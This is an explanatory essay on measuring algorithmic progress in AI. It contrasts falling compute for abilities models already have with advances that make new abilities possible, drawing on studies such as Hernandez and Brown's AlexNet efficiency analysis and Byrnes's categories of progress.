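# Cost reduction at fixed capability and algorithmic advances that make new capabilities possible

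## What does falling compute at a fixed capability measure?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement that comes from better training methods and better data rather than from more or faster computer chips. Researchers usually measure it by picking a level of performance that AI models have already reached and asking how much less computation a newer model needs to reach it. A claim that AI algorithms improve threefold each year therefore nearly always means that the computation needed to match an earlier result falls by two-thirds each year.

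The measure suits changes that let developers do the same training with less arithmetic. It is less suited to advances such as reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through long chains of thought before it answers, or longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. People value these advances mainly for abilities that earlier models lacked. Whether a measure of the compute needed for old results can also account for new abilities depends on how it works.

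### Compute, loss and scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

Training happens in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities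 for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that models learn skills at this stage such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as helpful assistants.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model typically gives the correct next token a one-in-twenty chance, its perplexity is 20. The training loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 3.0 in this example, and lower is better for both. Kaplan points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A benchmark score, the share of questions a model gets right on a standard test, reflects both pre-training and reinforcement learning. A researcher who tracks the compute needed to reach a given perplexity therefore leaves out the effect of post-training.

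Plot performance against training compute for models that share one fixed method, and the result is a scaling curve. For language models these curves are regular enough to write down. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly $6ND$. Adding parameters or text lowers the loss, but by less each time.

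### An improvement as a shift to the left

A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute, so the whole scaling curve moves to the left on a graph of performance against compute. Ho and colleagues measure the size of this shift by the reduction in compute, so one algorithm is two times better than another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

Suppose a developer's old method scores 50% on a test with $10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, and each doubling of compute adds five points. The developer then finds an improvement that makes training twice as efficient at every scale.

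| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, old method | Score, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 50% |
| 1 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 55% |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 55% | 60% |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 60% | 65% |

The developer can now reach the old score of 50% with half the compute, or use the same $10^{24}$ FLOP and score 55%. The improvement is a factor of two in either case, but the five-point gain depends on how steeply the score rises with compute. On a test where doubling the compute added only one point, the same improvement would raise the score by one point.

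Suppose a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with a new method matches the capability of a $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP run with the old one. The new run's effective compute is $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. Researchers call their estimate of this multiplier for a single improvement a compute-equivalent gain. If a developer's actual compute grows 5× in a year and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows 10×.

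Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds compute multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes finds ones of about 2×, and occasionally finds one of about 10× (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). In one well-documented case, DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this balance cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 for models as large as the leading ones of the time.

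The compute saving ranges from 2× to 4× depending on the size of the model. One number would describe the improvement everywhere only if the two curves were parallel, as they are in the invented table. If the new curve is steeper, the saving grows with training compute, and "twice as efficient" is true at only one point on the graph.

Researchers can also use effective compute to estimate how much of past progress came from scale and how much from methods. Ho and colleagues assumed that effective parameters and effective data in the formula above grew by a constant percentage each year relative to the actual amounts. They then fitted the formula to the perplexity of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, more compute and larger datasets account for 60–95% of the gains over the period and new algorithms for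 5–40%. The ranges are wide partly because compute and algorithms improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Following one level over time

The usual way to measure progress uses only part of this apparatus. A researcher picks a performance level, finds the models that reach it, and tracks the least training compute any of them used over time. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. The slope of the line is the rate of progress.

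The trend in compute at fixed capability is hard to measure because each data point requires a model's release date, score and estimated training compute, and companies often do not publish the compute. Once most new models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes them, so few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a long trend. With only a few models on each line, the slopes vary widely, and Ho reports outliers as implausible as 30,000× a year. Most published rates for training range from about 2× to tens of times a year.

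Counting distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, can make the least compute needed for a capability look very small. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so the reduction applies only to someone who already has BERT. Some of the studies that Ho surveys therefore try to exclude distilled models.

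Willison (2026) reproduces a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that compares the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with the cost of matching it today. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip per hour. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project for training a chatbot from scratch, takes 3.04 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs about $73. The resulting model scores slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a metric that combines 22 evaluations of knowledge and reasoning. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

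These are dollars, though, and training compute is only one of the things that set the bill. Byrnes offers a rough guess at how the 600 breaks down:

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software optimisation | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

The hardware factor has some support, since it compounds over seven years an Epoch AI estimate that chips deliver 30% more operations per dollar each year. The rest is a guess by Byrnes's own account, and he says he is not an expert on training language models and did not check the details. Nobody has run the experiments that would separate the factors.

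The split is a guess, but it shows how much larger a fall in cost can be than the fall in training compute. Cheaper chips do not reduce the number of operations, and what Byrnes calls optimisation, such as code that keeps the chips busy for more of the time, mostly does not either. Excluding both leaves 5 × 8 = 40, so on his numbers the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 40-fold, or 1.7× a year, while the cost fell 600-fold.

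The largest factor is data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat is trained on a collection that its makers filtered for educational material. Byrnes notes that the comparison uses tests of knowledge and reasoning, where such material should help a lot. The saving might well have been smaller if Karpathy had instead tried to match GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary web text, since any rate of progress depends on how performance is measured.

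### The price of running a model

The costs above are for making a model, but many of the most striking figures about cheaper AI are for using one to answer questions. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They identified the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

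The cost of running a model can be measured in the same way as the cost of training one, by fixing a capability level and tracking the lowest cost of reaching it over time. But the two costs can change separately. A developer might spend heavily on training to produce a small model that is cheap to run, for example through distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models.

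Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with technology. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a lower overall fall of 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To try to remove the effect of profit margins, they then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep margins thin. After also dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attribute the remaining fall of about 3× a year to better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes data and distillation.

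The cost of using AI can rise even as the price of a fixed level of capability falls. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the cost of running the best available models on these benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the models grew and wrote out longer chains of thought. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern for buyers. The quality-adjusted price per token roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A halving and a 13-fold fall can both describe the same market in overlapping years, so any of these figures should be quoted with what it holds fixed. The 13-fold figure does not estimate how fast training compute falls.

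### Where the recipe can start

Each of these calculations divides an earlier cost by a later one, so it only works for a capability level that some model has already reached. Karpathy can report a 600-fold fall, from $43,000 for GPT-2 to $73 for nanochat, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in 2019.

In the invented table, suppose that $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is the largest training run anyone can afford, and that nobody scored above 60% before the improvement. Afterwards, a researcher who follows the recipe finds that the compute needed for 50%, 55% and 60% has halved. At 65% the researcher has only one number, the compute used by the first run to get there. Later savings at 65% can be measured against that number, but it does not measure how large an advance it was to reach 65%.

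## How does making an old ability cheaper differ from making a new one possible?

In the invented table, the improvement that halved the compute needed to reach 50% also took the developer past 60% for the first time. Whether the compute saving and the new result deserve separate names depends on how the new result came about, especially on what the old method would have needed to match it.

### Shifting the curve and shifting the paradigm

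In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to leading American models at lower cost, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* distinguished two kinds of progress. It starts from a curve relating training cost to capability. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An advance that makes training twice as efficient, a 2× compute multiplier, shifts this curve so that 40% costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. Amodei describes all the multipliers that companies find, from 1.2× to 10×, as "shifting the curve". He argues that companies use the savings to train smarter models, which are so valuable to them that they spend as much as before, or more.

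Amodei uses "shifting the paradigm" to mean a change in what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pre-training, with a small amount of other training on top. In 2024 they began to scale reasoning training as a second stage and found large gains in mathematics, coding competitions and similar tasks. This stage was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge improvements. He expected companies to quickly raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

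DeepSeek has released an example of each. DeepSeek-V3 was a pre-trained model, and Amodei considers its low cost part of the existing trend of falling costs. DeepSeek then released R1, which added reasoning training to V3 and roughly reproduced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. R1 caught the public's attention, but Amodei regards V3 as the real innovation and thinks R1 was probably very cheap to produce from it. A paradigm shift in his sense can therefore cost a company very little to adopt at first.

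Amodei's distinction is about where the compute goes. It doesn't separate old abilities from new ones, because he holds that shifting the curve also leads to smarter models.

### Improvements that resist a multiplier

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes sorts the same history by whether an improvement can be stated as a saving. He uses five categories.

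| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer, better optimisers | A huge gain from the Transformer, then perhaps 10× since 2018 |
| Long-context methods | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, size unknown |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, parallel training | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
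| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, no figure for training |
| Changes that "efficiency" does not describe | Feedback training, reasoning, multimodality, tools | None |

Feedback training here means reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is rewarded based on people's judgements of its answers. Multimodality is the ability to handle images or sound as well as text.

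Byrnes gives no efficiency figure for long context because he has not found a study that reports one, though a good experiment might produce it. He gives none for feedback training, reasoning, multimodality or tools because he thinks efficiency is the wrong way to describe them.

Amodei counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware as a shift of the curve. Byrnes puts this work in its own category because it leaves the number of operations unchanged and because it has a limit, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.

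To find out why companies put so much effort into it, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly all the time contestants saved came from doing fewer operations, and everything else contributed a speedup of only about 1.1×. But the contest's starting code already included FlashAttention and other software optimisations, so the results don't measure their contribution. For the earlier period, Gundlach compared the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with Karpathy's $672 replication in 2024. After he accounted for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, a cost reduction of about 2.25× remained, though he warns that the true figure could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

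He explains the effort by saying that much of this work is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing". It lets developers train much larger models that would otherwise be impractical.

### Four senses of a new ability

"Enabling" is a vague word, and so is "new". The invented table helps to separate what people mean by them. Suppose again that the largest run anyone can afford is $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and that the old method scores 60% there. A developer then scores higher with a new method on the same budget. Here are four ways that could happen:

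| Sense of "new" | What changed | What the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Newly affordable | The new method is twice as efficient at every scale and scores 65% | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the budget |
| Steeper curve | Each doubling of compute now adds ten points instead of five, and the new method scores 70% | 16 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the budget |
| New input | The developer adds a second kind of training and scores 65% | Depends on the test and on how the second stage is counted |
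| Out of reach | The old method levels off at 62% however much compute it gets | No amount is enough |

An improvement that makes an ability affordable brings forward the date of something the old method would have reached anyway with more compute. Training compute for the leading language models has been growing about 5× a year. At that rate, an ability that the old method would reach at ten times today's largest run is roughly a year and a half away.

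In the steeper-curve example, the new method saves 4× at the full budget, 2× at half the budget, and nothing at a quarter. The old method can still reach the same capability, but the resources it needs grow faster than the new method's.

The original graph has no axis for a new input, such as the compute used for reasoning training. A researcher can add this to the pre-training compute and plot the total, but the two stages improve different things. For example, reasoning training can raise a model's mathematics score without changing its pre-training loss.

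An ability is out of reach when it lies beyond the old method's limit. A new method that makes the ability possible would have a lower irreducible loss, $E$, in the loss formula that Ho and colleagues use. Missing information can also put an ability out of reach. A model that cannot search the web cannot report the score of a match played after its training data ends, even with more training on the same data.

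### Where four advances fit

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at about 7×, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. If that gain were constant, an LSTM could match a Transformer's abilities with about seven times the compute. But they add that the figure could be too low if the Transformer also let developers make better use of more compute.

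Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29× less to reach a lower one, which suggests that its loss falls faster as compute increases. The experiments were small, and the researchers concede that LSTMs might scale better than they found if tuned more thoroughly.

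These experiments also can't show whether some abilities were entirely out of the LSTM's reach. Before fitting the curves, Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same irreducible loss, 1.9, from the results of both designs. Curves that fall towards the same floor will both eventually reach any loss above it, so the fit assumes that an LSTM could match a Transformer's loss with enough compute.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few, so it can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Gundlach and colleagues take a gain of about 2× from earlier studies and treat it as the same at every scale, which puts mixture-of-experts in the newly affordable group. Byrnes raised his own estimate to about 3× after a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3.

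The constant gain is an assumption, though, and it affects estimates of progress. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models and the gain stays constant, the models make no progress relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same compute, but appear to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also note that since 2023 developers have found better ways to scale the number of experts, which might make the gain grow with compute. In that case, some of the gain from mixture-of-experts would count as a steeper curve.

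FlashAttention is harder to classify because it doesn't change the number of operations. It reorganises the attention calculation, in which a model relates each token to others in the text, so that the chip spends less time moving data. According to Byrnes, the original version made some training setups three times faster and sped up others by less. Its compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1 when measured in FLOP, but in time or money it is an ordinary cost reduction that makes larger models practical.

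Gundlach's word "impractical" can refer to limits other than money, however. A larger model may be impractical because training would take too long, which more chips might solve. If the data does not fit in a chip's memory, allowing more operations does not help, and the model remains impractical until someone changes the software or the hardware.

People disagree most about feedback training. Gundlach and colleagues call instruction fine-tuning and constitutional AI "capability-enabling" methods, which change how useful a model is without making pre-training more efficient. Instruction fine-tuning trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, and constitutional AI uses written principles to guide the feedback. Amodei does not treat feedback training as a paradigm shift, and developers spent very little compute on it. However, it added a stage that older models lacked, which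 suggests a new input.

There is also a case for the steeper curve. In his 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suggests that feedback training and reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but likely became very important at the scale of GPT-4. On this view, their value depends on how much pre-training came first. Applying the same feedback training to pre-trained models of many sizes would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

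### One shift read in two directions

There is a serious objection to separating the two categories. As the invented table showed, shifting the scaling curve to the left both reduces the compute needed for an old score and raises the score for a fixed budget, and Anson Ho uses the same diagram to explain both effects. If every improvement is a shift of this kind, then "cheaper" and "newly possible" describe the same change, and a separate category for new abilities adds nothing. Amodei's account of companies turning each saving into a smarter model fits this objection well.

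A commenter on Byrnes's post applied this reasoning to the changes Byrnes had set aside. Fine-tuning, feedback training and reasoning training all raise benchmark scores, so a small model that has had them can match a larger model that has only been pre-trained. Dividing the larger model's compute by the smaller one's gives an efficiency gain like any other. The commenter concluded that these methods belong with the core algorithmic improvements.

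Byrnes replied that he had not meant to suggest they don't count, and he reworded parts of the post to clarify its scope. He was asking whether they could explain the fast rates of progress that Epoch AI and Amodei had published, and he thought they could not. He believed Epoch AI had measured perplexity rather than benchmark scores, and Amodei's passage about compute multipliers did not sound to him like a description of post-training. The commenter agreed that Amodei discusses reasoning training separately, but answered that perplexity alone is no longer a good enough measure now that developers put more effort into reasoning.

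Byrnes explained why these methods don't account for two particular claims, but he did not show that the methods can't be converted into compute, so he did not refute the commenter's main point. The conversion works when a larger old-style model reaches the same score, and researchers have used it to estimate how much compute reasoning training is worth.

The objection fully covers newly affordable abilities, and it covers steeper curves if the multiplier is quoted with the scale at which it holds. For a new input, it works only for individual tests, because the multiplier can differ between them. Reasoning training could give a large multiplier on a mathematics test and none on perplexity. A reasoning model also uses more compute to answer each question, which a ratio of training compute leaves out.

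The objection fails for abilities that are out of reach of the old method, since there is no larger old-style model to put in the ratio. The commenter's own examples, advanced mathematics and the independent use of tools, seem to be of this sort. Reasoning training made them possible, and the commenter says they were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the limits of those two models don't tell us what GPT-4's method would have achieved with a thousand times the compute, so the old method might have reached these abilities with enough of it.

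The diagram can also fail in the opposite direction, when a compute saving brings no new ability. Suppose the largest model so far took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Distillation may let a developer reproduce its abilities with much less compute, but Anson Ho points out in a note that it gives no access to higher capabilities at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The curve shifts left, but its top stays at the same height.

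### Flat curves and the choice of metric

To distinguish an ability the old method could reach with enough compute from one it can't reach at all, a researcher would look at how the method's score changes as compute grows. A score that stays at zero through repeated increases may not mean that the method can't do the task, given the dispute about "emergent" abilities.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-token answer and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It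 then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so a smooth improvement in the model can look like a sudden jump in the score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by how far they were from the correct one, instead of as right or wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

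Later work supports part of this. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the researchers scored the two exam tests with smoother metrics, including the probability the model gave to the correct option.

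Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size that differed only in their random starting point could split into a group that managed a task and a group that failed. As models grow, the share that succeeds rises gradually, but any one series of models may show a sudden jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the moment when a model learns which parts of the text to attend to for the task. That study used ten differently initialised versions of each of five small models. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that better metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

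The old method doesn't need one fixed amount of compute to reach abilities of this kind, because two runs of the same size can give different results. A flat score is also weak evidence that a method has reached its limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Du and colleagues' models stayed at about 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing, until their loss reached the threshold. A researcher who saw only the early results could easily have wrongly concluded that pre-training would never teach a model to pass such exams.

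## Why did OpenAI's 2020 study expect its own figure to be too low?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI study, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown thought this figure was probably too low because it leaves out any gain AlexNet itself made over earlier methods. To measure the gain from an algorithm that makes a new capability possible, researchers have to estimate what older methods would have needed to reach that capability, and usually nobody has tried to find out.

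### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown first trained AlexNet on ImageNet, about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Its top-5 accuracy was 79.1%, the share of test pictures for which its five best guesses included the correct label. They then trained later designs, mostly with public code and standard settings, and counted the epochs (passes through all the training pictures) each needed to match that accuracy. Multiplying the epochs by the number of training pictures and the operations per picture gives the training compute.

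AlexNet took 90 epochs and about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, took 4 epochs and about $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. These designs set successive records for the least compute:

| Design | Year | Compute saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44× |

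Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

A design can be more capable than AlexNet and still set no efficiency record. VGG-11 finished training with a top-5 accuracy of 86.8%, nearly eight points above AlexNet, but it needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level, so it was a step backwards by the study's measure.

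Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in English-to-French translation. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system built from LSTMs, took $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train. Three years later a Transformer matched its performance with 61 times less compute, a fifth of the way through a training run of $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. They also found savings of 8× in the board game Go and 5× in the video game Dota 2, but each came from a single research group over a year or less.

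The 44× figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its training had ended there, the saving would have been 30× and the doubling time less than two months longer. Adjusting how fast the later models learned during training often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. These effects are small compared with the omission that worried Hernandez and Brown.

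### What AlexNet itself contributed

AlexNet outperformed every earlier system, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts its lead in the 2012 ImageNet contest at about 11 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown reason that matching it by enlarging an earlier system would have taken far more compute, so AlexNet was itself a large saving in the compute needed for that performance. The 44-fold figure leaves out this saving because it uses AlexNet as its baseline and counts only later reductions. They conclude that 44× "may strongly underestimate" algorithmic progress on image classification during the period.

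OpenAI's researchers did not estimate the saving their figure left out, which they considered harder to measure. They gave the example of scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They guessed, without calculating it, that this could easily need 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. A large gap is plausible because DQN's network picks moves without looking ahead, whereas AlphaGo combines its networks with a search through possible continuations. According to an appendix, there was too little information to include the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo in the efficiency comparisons.

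In its announcement of the study, OpenAI makes the claim more general. When a system first gains an ability, a better algorithm may have reduced the resources needed from "totally infeasible" to "merely high". OpenAI concludes that new capabilities generally account for more of the conceptual progress than the efficiency gains researchers observe afterwards.

### Brute force and the travelling salesman

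Hernandez and Brown support this by pointing to the distant past, when many problems could be solved only by brute force, which means trying every possible answer. Algorithmic progress replaced brute force with methods whose computing needs grow more slowly as the problem gets larger, and this made many abilities possible. Measured from that starting point, the total gain would be astronomically larger than any saving observed since.

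The travelling-salesman problem shows how large such a gain can be. The problem is to find the shortest route that visits each of $n$ cities once and returns to the start, given the distances between them. Brute force tries every order, which takes roughly $n!$ steps. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, found a faster method. For each group of cities and each possible last stop, the program stores only the shortest path, because the best route can't start with a longer path through the same cities to the same stop. There are about $2^n$ groups, $n$ last stops and $n$ ways to extend each path, so the method takes roughly $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ steps.

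| Cities | Brute force, $n!$ | Bellman–Held–Karp, $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 800 | 0.15× |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 102,400 | 35× |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 5.8 billion× |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 × 10³²× |

At a billion steps a second, brute force needs about 77 years for 20 cities, and the better method needs less than half a second. For 40 cities, brute force would take far longer than the age of the universe, and the better method needs about 20 days.

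The problem's later history also fits the argument. *TSP Escapes the $O(2^n n^2)$ Curse* (2024) reports that nobody improved on the 1962 bound for sixty years, and its own improvement is a factor that grows very slowly with $n$. Measurements starting in 1962 would have shown almost no progress on the bound, because nearly all the progress came with the step that made 20 cities manageable. As of April 2026, *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) still lists replacing the 2 in $2^n$ with a smaller number as a notorious open problem.

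But the gain in the last column depends on the number of cities, so no single entry can stand for all of them. It is 35 at 10 cities and $4.6 \times 10^{32}$ at 40, and at 5 cities the clever method is slower. The gain grows without limit as the problem gets larger. It is also a poor guide to what people can do in practice. By 2006, researchers had found an optimal route through 85,900 cities by exploiting the structure of that particular problem, although $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ for 85,900 cities has almost 26,000 digits.

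Hernandez and Brown accept this, writing that such comparisons sometimes yield an astronomical number that may not have much meaning. In those cases, they recommend looking at the whole scaling curve. For the travelling salesman problem, the two formulas give the curves, which show where the methods cross and how quickly the gap between them grows. Nobody has a formula for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy with a neural network or with the methods that came before AlexNet, so those curves have to come from experiments.

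### The experiment nobody ran

Nobody has measured how much compute an earlier system would have needed to match AlexNet, and it is unclear which system to scale up for the comparison. Most of AlexNet's competitors relied on hand-designed image features, and more compute might have done little for them. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type that dates back to 1989, and a larger early network of that type might have come much closer to matching it.

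Some of AlexNet's 11-point lead probably came from extra compute, which an estimate of its algorithmic gain would have to subtract. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known results, reports that using such chips for machine learning was uncommon before 2012. It also finds that compute for these results doubled about every two years until 2012, the year of AlexNet, and every 3.4 months afterwards.

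Hernandez and Brown first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute. The only way they saw to observe this was to hire capable physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern methods and keep the recent literature from them, which would be very expensive.

The cost of a run that never took place is also hard to interpret, because nobody would have paid for it. If enlarging DQN to play Go would have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute, inventing AlphaGo did not save DeepMind that compute, because DeepMind would never have used it. The factor of 1,000 makes more sense as a delay of roughly three years, since OpenAI's analysis found that the compute used in the largest runs grew tenfold each year. A gap of $10^{32}$ does not correspond to any realistic wait, so it is more natural to say the old method could not do the task.

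The LSTM is a rare case in which researchers went back and scaled up an old method, and it fell further behind the Transformer as the target got harder. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolating to 2023 levels, they get 352× for an early Transformer. The largest LSTM run was below $10^{17}$ FLOP, while 2023 levels are about $10^{22}$. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers such a long extrapolation one of the study's suspicious aspects, since the advantage might change with scale.

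A benchmark for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation problem common in industry, shows another way to count problems that older methods could not solve. Robert Bixby timed successive versions of commercial software on 1,892 problems, recording the limit of 30,000 seconds whenever a program failed to finish. The total time fell 500,000-fold over about 20 years. This underestimates the speedup, because the unsolved problems would have taken longer than the limit. Hernandez and Brown point out that they instead began measuring only after someone had demonstrated AlexNet's ability. They also warn that Bixby ran a company that sold this kind of software and had an incentive to show large gains. His method includes progress made before a problem could be solved, but the result depends on the time limit he chose.

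### The choice of target

Researchers can also look for the missing progress by choosing a harder target than AlexNet's accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to the results of 124 image classifiers to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach different levels of accuracy was falling. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess and is about 63% for AlexNet.

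| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Time for required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The rates differ by more than a factor of ten, but nearly all of the difference comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third. This agrees with a check by Hernandez and Brown, who repeated their measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger 2015 design, and got a doubling time of 17 months instead of 16. At 88%, close to the best results of the time, the estimate implies that the required compute falls about 250,000-fold a year.

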